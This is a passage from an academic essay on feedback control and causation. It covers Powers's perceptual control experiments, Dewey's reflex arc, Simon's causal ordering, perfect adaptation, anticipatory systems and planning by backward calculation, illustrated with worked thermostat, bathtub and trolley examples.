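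Powers gives the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns its head to follow a bug. The head turns by as many degrees as the bug moves, because the geometry of light requires exactly this much turning to keep the bug's image in one place on the retina. The bird's nerves and muscles could be irregular and change from day to day without altering this relation much, so the relation does not show that the nervous system converts images into head movements with great precision.

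Powers deliberately produced the illusion by changing how the handle affected the cursor. He gave the handle a weak effect near the centre of its range and a stronger one towards the edges. If, for example, moving it half a unit shifts the cursor by 0.75 and moving it a full unit shifts the cursor by 3, then a disturbance four times as large takes only twice as much handle movement to cancel. A graph of handle against disturbance would flatten out, and a psychologist might report that people under-respond to large disturbances. His subjects' curve was the inverse of the function in his computer. They controlled the cursor as accurately as before, and most of them noticed no difference.

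He then altered the function so that the handle moved the cursor the wrong way near the centre. Some subjects complained that the handle was broken. But they learned to jump across the region where the feedback was positive, and outside it they again followed the inverse curve.

Powers applied the same reasoning to rats that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its supply at two pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, it will press 20 times a minute, and if each takes 20 presses, it will press 40 times. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute to the 10-press schedule, pressing will drop to 10 a minute, and with two free pellets it will stop. The rat's behaviour can change this much without any change in the rat itself. Powers reported that observations agreed with both predictions, except on schedules that demanded excessive effort.

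A later dispute shows how hard it can be to tell when the illusion is occurring. People who draw an ellipse slow down where it curves tightly. As *Biological kinematics* explains, speed varies roughly as curvature to the power of minus one-third, so the hand moves half as fast round a bend eight times as tight. The same relation appears in walking and in movements of the eyes and tongue, and many researchers take it as a clue to how the body produces movement. Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, argue that it is not such a clue. They had a person use a mouse to draw ellipses with a cursor while a hidden disturbance also moved the cursor. The cursor's speed varied as the 0.3 power of the radius of the bend, close to the expected one-third. The power for the mouse was only 0.05, so the hand did not follow the law even though the cursor did.

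Marken and Shaffer also argue that the law follows from the way researchers calculate speed and curvature. For any curved movement, speed equals the cube root of the radius times the cube root of a further quantity, and they say that leaving this quantity out of the analysis guarantees the result. Critics replied that the further quantity itself depends on speed and curvature, which makes the formula true of any movement. The critics seem right, because the formula also holds for a toy train going round an elliptical track at constant speed, without slowing down at the bends as the law requires. The experiment with the mouse is better evidence. It shows that the law describes the path people are trying to produce, not the hand movements that produce it. It does not explain why people choose to produce a path with that timing.

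### The test for the controlled variable

If correlations point to the wrong variables, researchers need another way to find out what a system controls. The usual method is what Powers called the test for the controlled quantity. The researcher guesses which variable the system controls, applies a disturbance, and works out how much the variable should change if nothing opposes it. If it changes much less, she looks for whatever is opposing the disturbance. She also checks whether the system has to sense the variable to keep it steady, because a nail can hold an object steady without sensing anything.

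Powers tried the test with four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four by the same amount, two in one direction and two in the other. He asked the subject to pick one and hold it still. The chosen cursor stayed in place and the others wandered. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

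The handle's correlation with cursors that the subject was not controlling ranged from 0 to 0.8. Its correlation with the controlled cursor was near zero, so anyone who inferred the subject's goal from the highest correlation would have chosen a cursor he was not controlling.

Powers next asked subjects to keep some other feature of the display constant. Most were baffled at first, but they found they could keep two cursors level with each other while both drifted up and down, or keep three in a straight line. He counted 16 features a person could control with that one handle, though only one at a time. The equipment was the same in every case, so the person must have determined which feature stayed constant and at what value.

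Watching someone's actions is a poor substitute for this test. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed 102 people a video of two pens pulling on two knotted rubber bands over a whiteboard. One person moved one pen about, and a volunteer moved the other to keep the knot over a dot. None of the viewers worked out what the volunteer was trying to do. Many thought the aim was to copy the other person or to draw something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In a later study, 5 of the 40 people told to watch the knot got it right, compared with 4 of the 39 told to watch the pen.

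Willett and colleagues then built a model whose only goal was to keep the knot in place, and its pen movements correlated with the volunteer's at 0.98. The model fitted best when its target for the knot was slightly to one side of the dot. They concluded that the volunteer was viewing the board from an angle and keeping the knot where it looked to be over the dot. The test can therefore reveal a small difference between what someone controls and what they were asked to control.

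It can also change how we classify familiar behaviour. Ernest Nagel gave the knee-jerk as an example of a reflex that has no goal. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on behaviour in honey bees, describes the knee-jerk as control of the stretch in the thigh muscle. The doctor's hammer stretches the muscle, and the leg kicks because the muscle resists. If so, the kick is not the goal of the reflex, just as the boxing kangaroos were not the volunteer's goal.

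### Faithfulness

Statisticians have developed methods for working out causes from records alone, without experiments. Many of these methods assume faithfulness, meaning that variables linked by causation will also be statistically dependent. Such a method typically removes the link between any two variables that turn out to be uncorrelated. Given Kennaway's simulation, it would connect the disturbance directly to the output and leave the controlled variable out altogether. (The standard methods also exclude causal loops, but Kennaway argues that extending them to loops does not solve this problem.)

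Everyone accepts that faithfulness can fail by coincidence. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of a man who exercises and then eats more. If a run burns 300 calories and makes him eat exactly 300 more, the two effects cancel and running has no net effect on his calorie balance. Defenders of faithfulness reply that such exact cancellation is very unlikely. If the run made him eat 280 more instead, his calorie balance would again depend on whether he ran.

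Kennaway's examples do not depend on such luck. Halving or doubling the controller's gain still produces correlations near zero, provided the controller is fast enough for its disturbances. Collecting more data does not restore the correlation, because successful control removes it.

Interventions can still reveal the causes, because each half of the loop shows its effect once the other half is disabled. Someone could put the thermostat's sensor in a small box and set the box's temperature. With k at 9 and the dial at 20, the output is 18 when the box is at 18 degrees and 9 when it is at 19, so the sensed temperature affects the heater. They could then disconnect the thermostat and run the heater by hand, and the room would warm by a degree for each degree of output.

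Kennaway warns that an intervention on a controlled variable only adds another disturbance if it is too weak, like the pianist's fan heater, but may push the system into a state it never reaches in normal use if it is strong enough to succeed. For example, with integral control, a sensor stuck in a box at 18 degrees would make the heater's output climb by 18 degrees every hour until it reached its maximum.

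Weinberger thinks the failure of faithfulness is real but mostly harmless. He considers a steam engine with a Watt governor whose load briefly increases. The engine slows down, the governor lets in more steam, and the engine eventually returns to its earlier speed. Faithfulness fails because a chain of causes connects the brief load to the later speed, yet the later speed does not depend on whether the extra load occurred. This need not mislead anyone. Load and speed are dependent in a model of the first few seconds, but the brief load has no effect in a model of the long run, and Weinberger thinks it is then right to say that it isn't a cause of the long-run speed.

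He also argues that such failures help to make causal knowledge possible. If every small disturbance had lasting effects, everything would depend on everything else. We can explain an engine's speed today without knowing about every jolt it received last week, because the governor has corrected their effects.

This is a good answer for disturbances that come and go. But choosing a short time scale is not enough to deal with the zero correlation between output and controlled variable. When Kennaway made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller's response, that correlation was still zero, because the output was still the accumulated error. Weinberger's models also treat a quantity's rate of change as a variable in its own right, and this does help. In such a model, the error is a cause of the output's rate of change, and the two are perfectly correlated.

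A long-run model can also be correct and still omit what someone needs to know. Over a winter, the heater's output depends on the weather and the dial, and the room's temperature depends on the dial. A householder could use this model to plan her fuel purchases, but it would not help a repairman find out why the heater runs all day after a child puts an ice pack on the thermostat.

### How much of psychology is at stake?

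Powers concluded from his correlations that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down" when one studies control systems. Psychologists vary the conditions, measure behaviour, and treat whatever correlates with it as its cause. If most behaviour is control, they will overlook the inputs that matter, and the laws they find will be facts about the environment.

His results support a somewhat weaker claim. An experimenter who varies the disturbance at random and sees the handle move in response has found a real cause of the movement, though the disturbance acts through the cursor. But she cannot infer that the shape of the relation between disturbance and handle movement describes the person. She can check whether it does by changing how the handle affects the cursor, as Powers did.

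In some experiments, the response also comes too late to affect what the person sees. Suppose a psychologist shows someone a word for a twentieth of a second and asks her to name it. Powers thought that behaviour must affect what an organism senses in any normal circumstance, but laboratories can create abnormal circumstances. He might reply that she is still controlling something, such as whether she is following instructions. That may explain why she answers at all, but it doesn't explain why she reads "form" as "from".

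Some of a person's own characteristics also remain visible in a tracking task. Since the 1960s, engineers have used known disturbances to build models of the human controller. *Visuo‐manual tracking* describes how they split the hand's movement into a part that depends linearly on the disturbance and a remainder that includes noise and irregular sampling. People cannot cancel a disturbance perfectly, because they do not know what is coming and their responses are delayed and noisy. These imperfections reveal something about the person. For example, *Slower Visuomotor Corrections with Unchanged Latency are Consistent with Optimal Adaptation* found that elderly people's corrections were slower but did not start any later. Powers knew that engineers studied the limits of performance, but he deliberately confined his analysis to disturbances slow enough for people to keep up with, which helps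 to explain why his subjects looked so much like ideal controllers.

Later work has confirmed his measurements more than his forecast. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) still presented control theory as a revolution to come, 37 years after his paper. But researchers have fitted control models to individual people. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* reports an experiment in which people used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. The fitted settings differed between people but were consistent for each person. Perfect control would have hidden these differences, because everyone who cancels every disturbance produces the same record.

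## Circular causality and the order of causes in a loop

The causes in a control loop can be so hard to identify that one may wonder whether it makes sense to sort its signals into causes and effects. *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology*, published by the philosopher John Dewey in 1896, raised a similar doubt about stimulus and response long before engineers had a general theory of feedback. Psychologists of the time explained behaviour by the reflex arc, in which a sensation leads to activity in the brain and then to a movement. In a familiar example, a child sees a candle, reaches for it, burns its fingers and pulls its hand away. In this account, the light is the stimulus for reaching, and the burn is the stimulus for withdrawing.

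Dewey thought this account started in the wrong place. The child begins with looking, which takes movements of the head and eyes, rather than with a sensation of light. While reaching, it has to keep its eyes on the candle, because sight guides the arm. Dewey argued that the psychologists had described only an arc of the whole circuit. He made the same point about a sudden noise, which is a different experience for someone who is reading, hunting or keeping watch alone in the dark. What the hearer was already doing therefore helps to determine the stimulus. If she runs away, she does so partly to change what she hears.

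Dewey concluded that "stimulus" and "response" are teleological distinctions, names for the parts that events play in reaching an end. Touching eggs is a stimulus for a hen to sit only because we see the whole sequence as leading to chicks. Without that end in view, one thing just happens after another. He added that this holds whether or not the end is real, and applied it to a harvesting machine too. Suppose a child has reached for bright lights before and has sometimes played, sometimes found food and sometimes been burned. When it sees another light, it cannot tell what to do until it can tell what sort of light it is, so finding the stimulus and finding the response are one task. Dewey called the two "strictly correlative and contemporaneous".

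Hershberger thinks Dewey was, in effect, asking for control theory. Hershberger points out that the image of a flame moves across the retina at the same time as the eye turns, so neither looking nor seeing comes first.

Calling causation in a loop circular may mean any of three things. It may mean that an influence goes round the loop and comes back later, as when the heater's output affects the temperature a minute from now, which then affects the output. Dewey's reaching child illustrates this sense. It may mean that output and temperature influence each other at the same instant, as the word "contemporaneous" suggests. Or it may mean only that each value depends on the other once the room has settled.

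### The loop unrolled in time

A feedback loop with a delay fits easily with ordinary causation, because one can unroll it into a chain of causes over time. The temperature at noon affects the heater's output a moment later, which affects the temperature a moment after that. Nothing in the chain causes itself, since the temperature at noon and the temperature a minute later are different states.

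But calculating the loop in the obvious way, with the thermostat and the room taking turns, gives impossible temperatures. In the heated room with the simpler, proportional thermostat, the gain k is 9, the dial is at 20, and the room would stay at 10 degrees without heating. The thermostat senses 10 degrees and sets the output to 9 × (20 − 10) = 90, so the room goes to 10 + 90 = 100. The thermostat then senses 100 degrees and sets the output to 9 × (20 − 100) = −720, which means cooling, and the room goes to −710, far below absolute zero. The room should settle at 19 degrees, but each full turn multiplies its distance from 19 by the loop gain, −9.

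Powers showed that turn-taking of this kind settles only if the loop gain lies between −1 and 1. This range excludes any useful controller, because even with k just below 1, the room temperature would still change by more than half of any change in the outdoor temperature. He solved this by moving the output only part of the way towards its newly computed value at each step.

| Share of the way the output moves | Room temperature at successive steps |
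|---|---|
| All of it | 10, 100, −710, 6,580 |
| One fifth | 10, 28, 10, 28 |
| Three twentieths | 10, 23.5, 16.75, 20.125 |
| One tenth | 10, 19, 19, 19 |
| One twentieth | 10, 14.5, 16.75, 17.875 |

A share of 1/(1 + k), one tenth here, brings the room's temperature to 19 in one step. With a smaller share, the temperature approaches 19 without overshooting. At two tenths it swings between 10 and 28 forever, and at any larger share the swings grow.

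Powers concluded that one cannot treat behaviour as a series of instantaneous events passing round a loop, however short the steps, without limiting how fast things change. If each turn lasts a second instead of a minute, the room still reaches −710, but in two seconds instead of two minutes, because the calculation ignores the time that change takes. An output that covers a tenth of the distance in a one-minute step should cover only a twentieth in half a minute. With that rule, the calculated temperature after one minute is 19 for one-minute steps, 16.75 for half-minute steps and about 16.2 for quarter-minute steps. It approaches 15.7 as the steps get shorter still, so even the jump straight to 19 was a product of the coarse steps.

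Powers argued against psychologists who thought they could handle feedback by treating the result of each completed response as the next stimulus. His arithmetic shows that they were wrong about any system that senses and acts continuously. It is still consistent with ordinary causation, because every value in the corrected calculation depends on earlier values.

The crude calculation is right in some cases. Suppose a householder reads the thermometer each morning, sets a very powerful heater by the thermostat's rule and leaves it until the next day. The room will be at 100 degrees on the second morning. She will then turn the heater off, since it cannot cool, and the room will be back at 10 on the third morning and at 100 again on the fourth. These swings are real because the heater setting and the temperature change in turn, each determining the next.

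### Influence at the same instant

For most of his analysis, Powers treated the equations for the organism and its surroundings as true at the same time, rather than working through the loop in steps. He compared this to how physicists calculate as if both ends of a lever moved together, although the push travels along the lever as a wave. A real lever moved too fast bounces off its support, and the calculation fails. Simultaneous equations of this sort ignore short delays without implying that the delays are zero.

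Weinberger's *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* (2020) gives two reasons why causes and effects at equilibrium can look simultaneous when they are not. First, the delay between them may be tiny compared with the period under study. Second, values at equilibrium don't change, so the present value is the same as the earlier one. When the room has settled at 19 degrees and the heater's output at 9, the heater is responding to the temperature a moment ago, which was also 19.

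Hershberger's example of the eye comes closer to true simultaneity, because light crosses the eye in less than a billionth of a second. But the rest of the circuit, from the retina through the nerves to the muscles that turn the eye, takes many millions of times longer.

A loop with no delays would also be hard to make sense of. Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that the heater's output O rises with the room temperature P, with O = 2(P − 20). On an ordinary day, when P = O + 10, the two equations have one solution, a temperature of 30 degrees and an output of 20. A real room would not stay there. If a draught cooled it to 29 degrees, the output would fall to 18 and the room would cool towards 28, then 26. If a guest warmed it to 31, it would keep getting hotter. Powers warned that the algebra gives spurious answers once the loop gain reaches 1, and here it is 2. Both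 equations hold at 30 degrees, so they cannot explain why the temperature moves away from that value. Explaining this requires knowing how the loop responds over time to a small change.

This does not prove that simultaneous causation is impossible. But feedback gives no reason to believe in it.

### Solving for the causes

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that, even after a system has settled, the order in which its equations must be solved shows which values depend on which. Iwasaki (1988) sets out the procedure. The analyst writes an equation for each mechanism, with as many equations as unknowns, and finds the smallest group of equations that can be solved without the others. The analyst then solves that group, puts the results into the remaining equations and repeats the search. The variables that must be known before an equation can be solved are the direct causes of the variable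 it determines.

The procedure uses only the list of variables in each equation, not the exact formulas. However, it cannot identify causes from algebra alone, because whoever writes the equations must know the mechanisms and which quantities come from outside the system.

The thermostat with integral control, in which the error sets how fast the output changes, gives a surprising result. Its equations are

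P = O + D

dO/dt = k(R − P)

The dial sets R and the weather sets D. At any moment the heater already has some output, built up by past errors. That output and D directly determine the temperature. The temperature and R then determine how fast the output changes, so temperature affects output gradually.

At equilibrium the output has stopped changing, so dO/dt is zero and the second equation reduces to P = R. We can solve this equation without knowing anything about the weather or the heater, then use P in the first equation to find the output, O = P − D. In Simon's ordering, R now causes P, and P and D together cause O. The causal direction between output and temperature has reversed, although the room, the heater and the equation that connects them are unchanged.

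The proportional thermostat has no such order. Its equilibrium equations, P = O + D and O = k(R − P), both contain both unknowns, so one has to solve them together. The procedure therefore puts temperature and output in a single cluster with no arrow from one to the other. Whether a loop has this mutual dependence at equilibrium depends on the kind of controller.

Simon's ordering is not an order in time, although the reversed arrow makes the goal state, a room at 20 degrees, look rather like a final cause of the output that keeps it there. Earlier errors, while the room was still cold, produced the output that warmed it. The temperature that "causes" the output at equilibrium is itself set by R, which was there from the start. If the heater is too weak to bring the room to 20 degrees, the errors still drive it, but P never equals R, so no arrow runs from the goal state.

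### The bathtub

The best-known example of such a reversal is a bath with the tap running and the plug out. Iwasaki took it from Benjamin Kuipers's "The Bathtub Counterexample", and Iwasaki and Simon returned to it in 1994. In their model, the pressure at the bottom is proportional to the depth, and the outflow is proportional to the pressure and to the size of the drain.

Suppose 12 litres a minute flow into the bath and the water has settled at a depth of 30 centimetres, so 12 litres a minute also flow out. Someone then widens the drain by half. The outflow jumps to 18 litres a minute and the level starts to fall, which lowers the pressure at the drain and slows the outflow. At 20 centimetres the outflow is back to 12 litres a minute, and the level stops falling. The bath now holds less water, but the water leaves at the same rate as before the drain was widened.

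At equilibrium, the inflow fixes the outflow, the outflow and the drain fix the pressure, and the pressure fixes the depth. Most people would give the opposite order, saying that deeper water presses harder and so flows out faster. Iwasaki recovers this familiar order by replacing the equation "outflow equals inflow" with one for a bath that has not settled, in which the depth changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow. Depth then causes pressure, pressure causes outflow, and outflow slowly changes depth.

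The bath works much like the thermostat with integral control. The outflow corresponds to the temperature, the inflow to the dial setting, the drain to the weather and the depth to the heater's output. But nobody would say a bath is trying to match its outflow to its inflow, so this causal order cannot be what gives the thermostat a goal.

In the model of the unsettled bath, the pressure and the outflow still respond instantly, and only the depth takes time. We could slow those down too, but we cannot choose freely which variables to treat as instant. If pressure and depth respond slowly, the outflow cannot match the inflow quickly, because the inflow affects the outflow only through them. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, counts four correct equilibrium structures for the bath, depending on the time scale, and recovers each in a simulation by changing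 the interval between measurements.

### Perfect adaptation

*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) studies variables that behave like the outflow. A variable adapts perfectly if a lasting outside change moves it at first, but it returns to its original value as the system settles. The outflow adapts perfectly to the size of the drain, and the temperature of a room with integral control adapts perfectly to the weather.

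Blom and Mooij give a test for perfect adaptation that needs no simulation. One draws the causal order twice, once for the changing system and once for the settled one. If arrows lead from the outside influence to the variable in the first drawing but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly, provided the system settles. In the room, the weather affects the temperature from moment to moment, but at equilibrium the weather's only arrow goes to the output. The test can miss some adaptive systems, such as a basic enzyme reaction whose equations, as usually written, fail it.

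One of their examples is a simple model of a viral infection. Immune cells multiply when there are more than a certain number of infected cells and dwindle when there are fewer, so the immune response can hold steady only at that number. If the body starts to produce more of the cells that the virus attacks, infections rise for a while, and the immune response grows until the number of infected cells returns to its earlier level. The model contains no separate signal for that level. The rates at which immune cells multiply and die determine it.

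Perfect adaptation also causes trouble for programs that infer causes from records. Suppose a householder whose heater has integral control sets the dial each morning by rolling a die, and each evening records the settled temperature, the heater's output and the weather. In her records the temperature is independent of the weather, while the output depends on both. A program would draw arrows from temperature and weather to output. Those arrows are right for the settled room, but a repairman who used them to understand how the heater affects the room would mistakenly conclude that the temperature drives the output, when it is the output that warms the room.

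Blom and Mooij simulated a chain of four proteins in which each activates the next and the last inhibits the first. After a lasting change in the stimulus, the first three returned to their old levels and only the last changed permanently. This return to old levels, called perfect adaptation, may explain why programs that search for causal structure in real measurements of such proteins draw some arrows in the opposite direction from the one biologists expect. Measurement error may also explain it. Blom and Mooij don't claim that their model is realistic, and they doubt that the available data can settle the question.

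### Holding a variable still

The equilibrium order can give wrong predictions when a variable is held fixed. In the settled bath, outflow comes before depth, so changing the depth should not affect the outflow. But if someone uses a hose to hold the water at 40 centimetres with the original drain, the outflow rises to 16 litres a minute, 12 from the tap and 4 from the hose. The prediction is even worse for the heated room. If a powerful air conditioner holds the room at 18 degrees on the ordinary day, the equation O = P − D predicts an output of 8, but the output keeps climbing, as it did with the sensor stuck in a box, until the heater reaches its maximum.

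Dash saw such failures as a reason to distrust causal models of systems at equilibrium. Fixing the depth and then letting the bath settle gives a different model from letting it settle and then fixing the depth. Researchers often take the second approach, building a model from settled data and then using it to predict the effect of a change, and for systems like these their predictions will be wrong.

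Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, defends the equilibrium models with the example of a gas in a cylinder under a movable piston, where pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. If the piston can move, the weight on it fixes the pressure, and pressure and temperature together determine the volume. If a pin holds the piston in place, volume and temperature determine the pressure. The model for the free piston cannot predict what happens when the pin is inserted, and the model for the pinned piston cannot predict what happens when it is removed. Causal modellers notice only the first failure because they have a standard symbol for fixing a variable but, in an equilibrium model, none for releasing it. Weinberger concludes that the two models are equally good, each for its own situation.

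That is a fair defence of one settled model against the other, but neither is as fundamental as the model of the moving piston, from which one can derive both. The equilibrium model also does not show which variables to leave alone. Weinberger grants this in the 2025 paper on homeostasis and advises starting from the model of the changing system, which shows where the feedback runs. In the bath, fixing the depth, the pressure or the outflow would break the loop, while changing the tap or the drain would not. Within those limits, the equilibrium model is useful. For example, someone with a row of baths, each draining into the next, could use it to set a middle bath's drain so that the bath held a chosen reserve of water.

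### Keeping the circle in the model

Another approach is to represent the loop directly as a cycle. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation for how it responds to its direct causes. To predict the effect of an intervention that fixes a variable's value, one replaces its equation with that value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Many such models forbid cycles, but cyclic structural causal models allow them.

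This works well for the proportional thermostat. One equation gives temperature from output, P = O + D, and the other gives output from temperature, O = 9(R − P). Fixing either variable leaves the equation for the other intact, so the model correctly predicts the results of boxing in the sensor or running the heater by hand. The model has a causal arrow in each direction, and both are correct. Simon's procedure put the two variables in one cluster and did not show the arrows between them.

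A cyclic model needs a solution, and some loops have none. For the wrongly wired heater with a gain of exactly 1, the equations are O = P − 20 and P = O + 10, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. Even when a solution exists, the model may not show whether the system would ever reach it. With a gain of 2, for example, the equations for the same heater still give a room temperature of 30 degrees.

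Integral control is harder to fit in. Its equation at equilibrium is 0 = k(R − P), which no longer contains O, so we cannot use it to find what output a given temperature would produce. Likewise, the equilibrium equation for the depth of the bath does not contain the depth. Blom and Mooij cite earlier work that found that structural causal models cannot fully capture the effects of interventions on an enzyme reaction at equilibrium. They prefer to draw one graph for the effects of interventions and another for the statistical independences, because no single graph represents both in these systems.

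### A new kind of causation?

The best case for treating circular causality as something new is that a loop has effects that cannot be attributed to any one of its parts. Powers treated the straight line from stimulus to behaviour as the special case in which the loop gain is zero. For Hershberger, the straight-line relations from the reference to the controlled variable and from the disturbance to the output emerge from the loop as a whole. Neither relation is a component of the loop, and in his diagram both run against its direction. Someone who traced the signals one part at a time could miss both relations.

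But these are the same two relations that Simon's procedure finds at equilibrium for integral control, where R fixes P, and D helps to fix O. They follow from equations in which each influence takes effect at once or later, so nothing else has to act on the system. The reversed arrow is no contradiction either. In Weinberger's example, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat may raise the room's temperature five minutes later but not an hour later, and both statements are true because they concern different times.

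This makes circular causality an arrangement of ordinary causes that looks different at different time scales. It doesn't follow that only the shortest scale is real. Weinberger points out that even simple causal claims depend on a time scale. Rainfall affects wheat yields, and over a few years the wheat has no noticeable effect on the rain, but over a century farming does affect the climate. Treating rain as an outside cause therefore assumes the shorter period. Weinberger argues that causal models always rest on such choices about what is independent of what.

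A complete model of every moment might make the others unnecessary for prediction, but someone using it to answer a causal question would still have to choose a period, because the answer can differ from one period to another. A woman who asks whether moving her well-regulated house to a colder town would make her living room colder is asking about the temperature after the room has settled, and the answer is no. For the first half hour after a cold front, the answer is yes.

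Dewey would probably not have objected to this conclusion. He wrote that, as a physical process, a reflex is one continuous redistribution of moving matter, like the burning of a log, with no part marked as stimulus or response. He wanted to know why people divide the circuit where they do, and he thought it depended on which part was giving trouble. For example, someone explaining why the heater came on will start with the cold room, but will start with the heater if the question is why the room got warm.

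## Prediction and planning backward from a goal

The thermostats described so far respond only once there is an error. That works when heat arrives quickly, but heat from pipes under a concrete floor may take three hours to reach the room. Suppose that at three in the morning such a room is at its setting of 20 degrees, with D at 10 and the floor adding the other 10. At six, a hard frost will bring D down to 0. An ordinary thermostat won't increase its output before six, because there is no error, and the room will then stay cold until at least nine. A controller with a weather forecast can double its output at three, so that the extra heat arrives with the frost.

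The heater runs at three because of the forecast, which already exists by then, not because of the frost at six. The interventionist test supports this, since altering the forecast at three would change what the heater does then, while diverting the cold front at five would not. If something diverts the front, the forecast was wrong and the room warms towards 30 degrees.

### Rosen's anticipatory systems

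In *Anticipatory Systems*, first published in 1985, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (2012) built a general theory on this idea. He wrote that, strictly speaking, an anticipatory system is one whose present change of state depends on future circumstances, and that scientists exclude such systems because they violate causality. But an organism can contain a model of itself and its surroundings, and the model's predictions can affect what the organism does now. Rosen thought a system with a good model would behave in many ways like a true anticipatory system, so he redefined the term to cover any system that contains a predictive model and changes its state according to the model's predictions about a later time.

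Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, quotes Rosen's earlier remark that the actual stimulus is the prediction rather than the data behind it. Chrisley points out that an anticipation involves two times, the time at which it exists and the time it is about. A woman can have one expectation about Christmas Day on 23 December and a different one on the 24th, and either may be inaccurate. On Chrisley's account, a state is an anticipation roughly if it guides behaviour in the way anticipations do, as when someone puts out a hand shaped to catch a ball that has not arrived. Deciding to see a stone as an anticipatory system does not make it one.

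The heater ran even though the forecast frost never came, so a future frost can't have caused it to run. This refutes Judith Rosen's claim, in her preface to the second edition of her father's book, that for living things the future is "as powerful a causal force on current behavior as the past". *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, an introduction to the theory, takes the more careful view that these systems do not violate causality. Rosen himself set aside whether a model is good, because he wanted to know how having one changes a system's behaviour.

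In his theory, a prediction is one more present stand-in for the goal state, but it is not itself a goal. Even with a forecast of frost, the controller still needs its setting of 20 to specify how warm the room should be.

### Three moves to zero

A weather forecast is about something the controller cannot influence. A planner must also predict the results of its own actions, and the result of the first action usually depends on later ones it has not yet chosen. The planner can deal with this by choosing the last action first.

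Suppose a trolley is at position 8 on a track and should be at 0 after three moves. Moving takes effort, so a plan's score is the sum of the squares of the three moves plus the square of the final distance from 0, and a lower score is better. Because the moves are squared, one long move adds more to the score than several short ones covering the same distance.

Suppose the trolley is at distance x from 0 with one move left. A move of length m towards 0 adds a penalty of m², and the remaining distance adds a penalty of (x − m)². The total penalty is lowest, at x²/2, when m is half of x.

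With two moves left, a move of m leaves the trolley at distance x − m with one move to go. The lowest possible total from there is (x − m)²/2, by the result just found. So the planner minimises m² + (x − m)²/2, which gives m = x/3 and a total of x²/3. Repeating this step gives the rule for three moves.

| Moves left | Share of the remaining distance to cover now | Lowest cost from here on |
|---|---|---|
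| 1 | 1/2 | x²/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | x²/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | x²/4 |

The trolley starts at 8 and covers a quarter of the distance to the goal, then a third of what is left, then half. Each move is −2, so it ends at 2. The penalty is 4 for each move and 4 for the final distance, 16 in all. Going the whole way in three equal moves would bring a penalty of about 21.3. The trolley therefore never reaches the goal, much as the room with the simpler thermostat settled at 19 when the dial was at 20. If the final distance counted ten times as heavily, the trolley would end at about 0.26.

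If someone pushes the trolley back to 9 after the first move has taken it to 6, the rule in the table still applies. The next move is a third of 9, which takes the trolley to 6, and the last is half of 6, which takes it to 3. Sticking to the original plan of "−2, −2, −2" would leave it at 5. Counting from the push, the total cost is 27 with the rule and 33 with the fixed list. Bernstein's argument against fixed lists of commands applies here too, but the corrections now come from a calculation about the future.

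The calculation runs backward through the planned moves, from the third to the first, but the planner finishes it before the trolley moves at all. If the trolley moves at ten, eleven and twelve o'clock, then at nine the planner can work out the rule for the twelve o'clock move, and a minute later the rule for the eleven o'clock move. A traveller does much the same at breakfast when she works back from a noon flight to when she must leave the house.

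Once someone has worked out the three fractions, the trolley needs only a card listing them (1/4, 1/3, 1/2) and a way to measure the distance. A system can therefore behave exactly like a planner without predicting anything while it acts, because someone did the predicting in advance. This makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system plans, a problem that also arises in the argument over models.

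### Throwing away most of the plan

A card is convenient for a problem this simple. Real problems have limits, such as a heater's maximum power, and conditions that nobody listed beforehand, so it is often easier to make a new plan at each step. In model predictive control, a controller measures the current state, uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed stretch of the future, and carries out only the first action. It then measures again and replans.

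For the trolley, this could mean always planning three moves ahead. From 8, the best plan is to go to 6, 4 and 2. The controller moves the trolley to 6 and makes a new plan from there, which is to go to 4.5, 3 and 1.5. It moves the trolley to 4.5 and plans again. After three moves, the trolley is at 3.375 instead of 2, as first planned, even though nothing has disturbed it. This is because the controller moves the deadline one move later each time it plans, so it never reaches the end of any plan.

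These discarded plans show how a future state can organise behaviour without occurring. The trolley moved to 6 because that was the first step on the best three-move route to 2, even though it was never going to be at 2 after three moves. The plan itself did exist while the controller used it.

Replanning also makes the forecasting heater less vulnerable to a wrong forecast. If the frost fails to arrive at six, a controller that replans every ten minutes will cut its output as soon as a new forecast or the thermometer shows the mistake, though the heat already in the floor will still come up. The forecast lets the controller act before there is an error, and feedback limits the damage when the forecast is wrong.

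### Assuming success

A planner can also treat its future success as evidence it has already observed, and infer which actions would most probably have led to it. This method is called planning as inference.

The trolley's problem can be restated as working out which path a drunk probably took. He starts at 8 and takes three steps of random length in either direction, with short steps more likely than long ones. A friend with poor eyesight then reports seeing him at 0. Suppose his steps and the friend's error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The larger the sum of the squared steps and the squared error, the less likely the path, and this is the same sum that is minimised in the trolley's problem. The most likely path therefore goes from 8 to 6, 4 and 2, with the friend off by 2.

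The planner treats "the trolley is at 0" as if it were evidence, although it has no such report, and then makes the moves that the evidence would suggest. This assumption exists before the moves do, even if the goal turns out to be impossible.

This method can mislead when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose a commuter imagines having arrived at work on time and asks how she got there. The express train would get her there on time one day in ten. The bus would do so nine days in ten, through any of a hundred equally likely combinations of red and green lights. If she starts with no preference between them, the single most likely way to have arrived on time is by express, because that has a 10 per cent chance if she takes the train, while each successful combination of lights has only a 0.9 per cent chance if she takes the bus. But she should take the bus, because she can't choose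 the lights and so has to add up the chances of all the combinations that would get her there on time.

### Reaching without a set path

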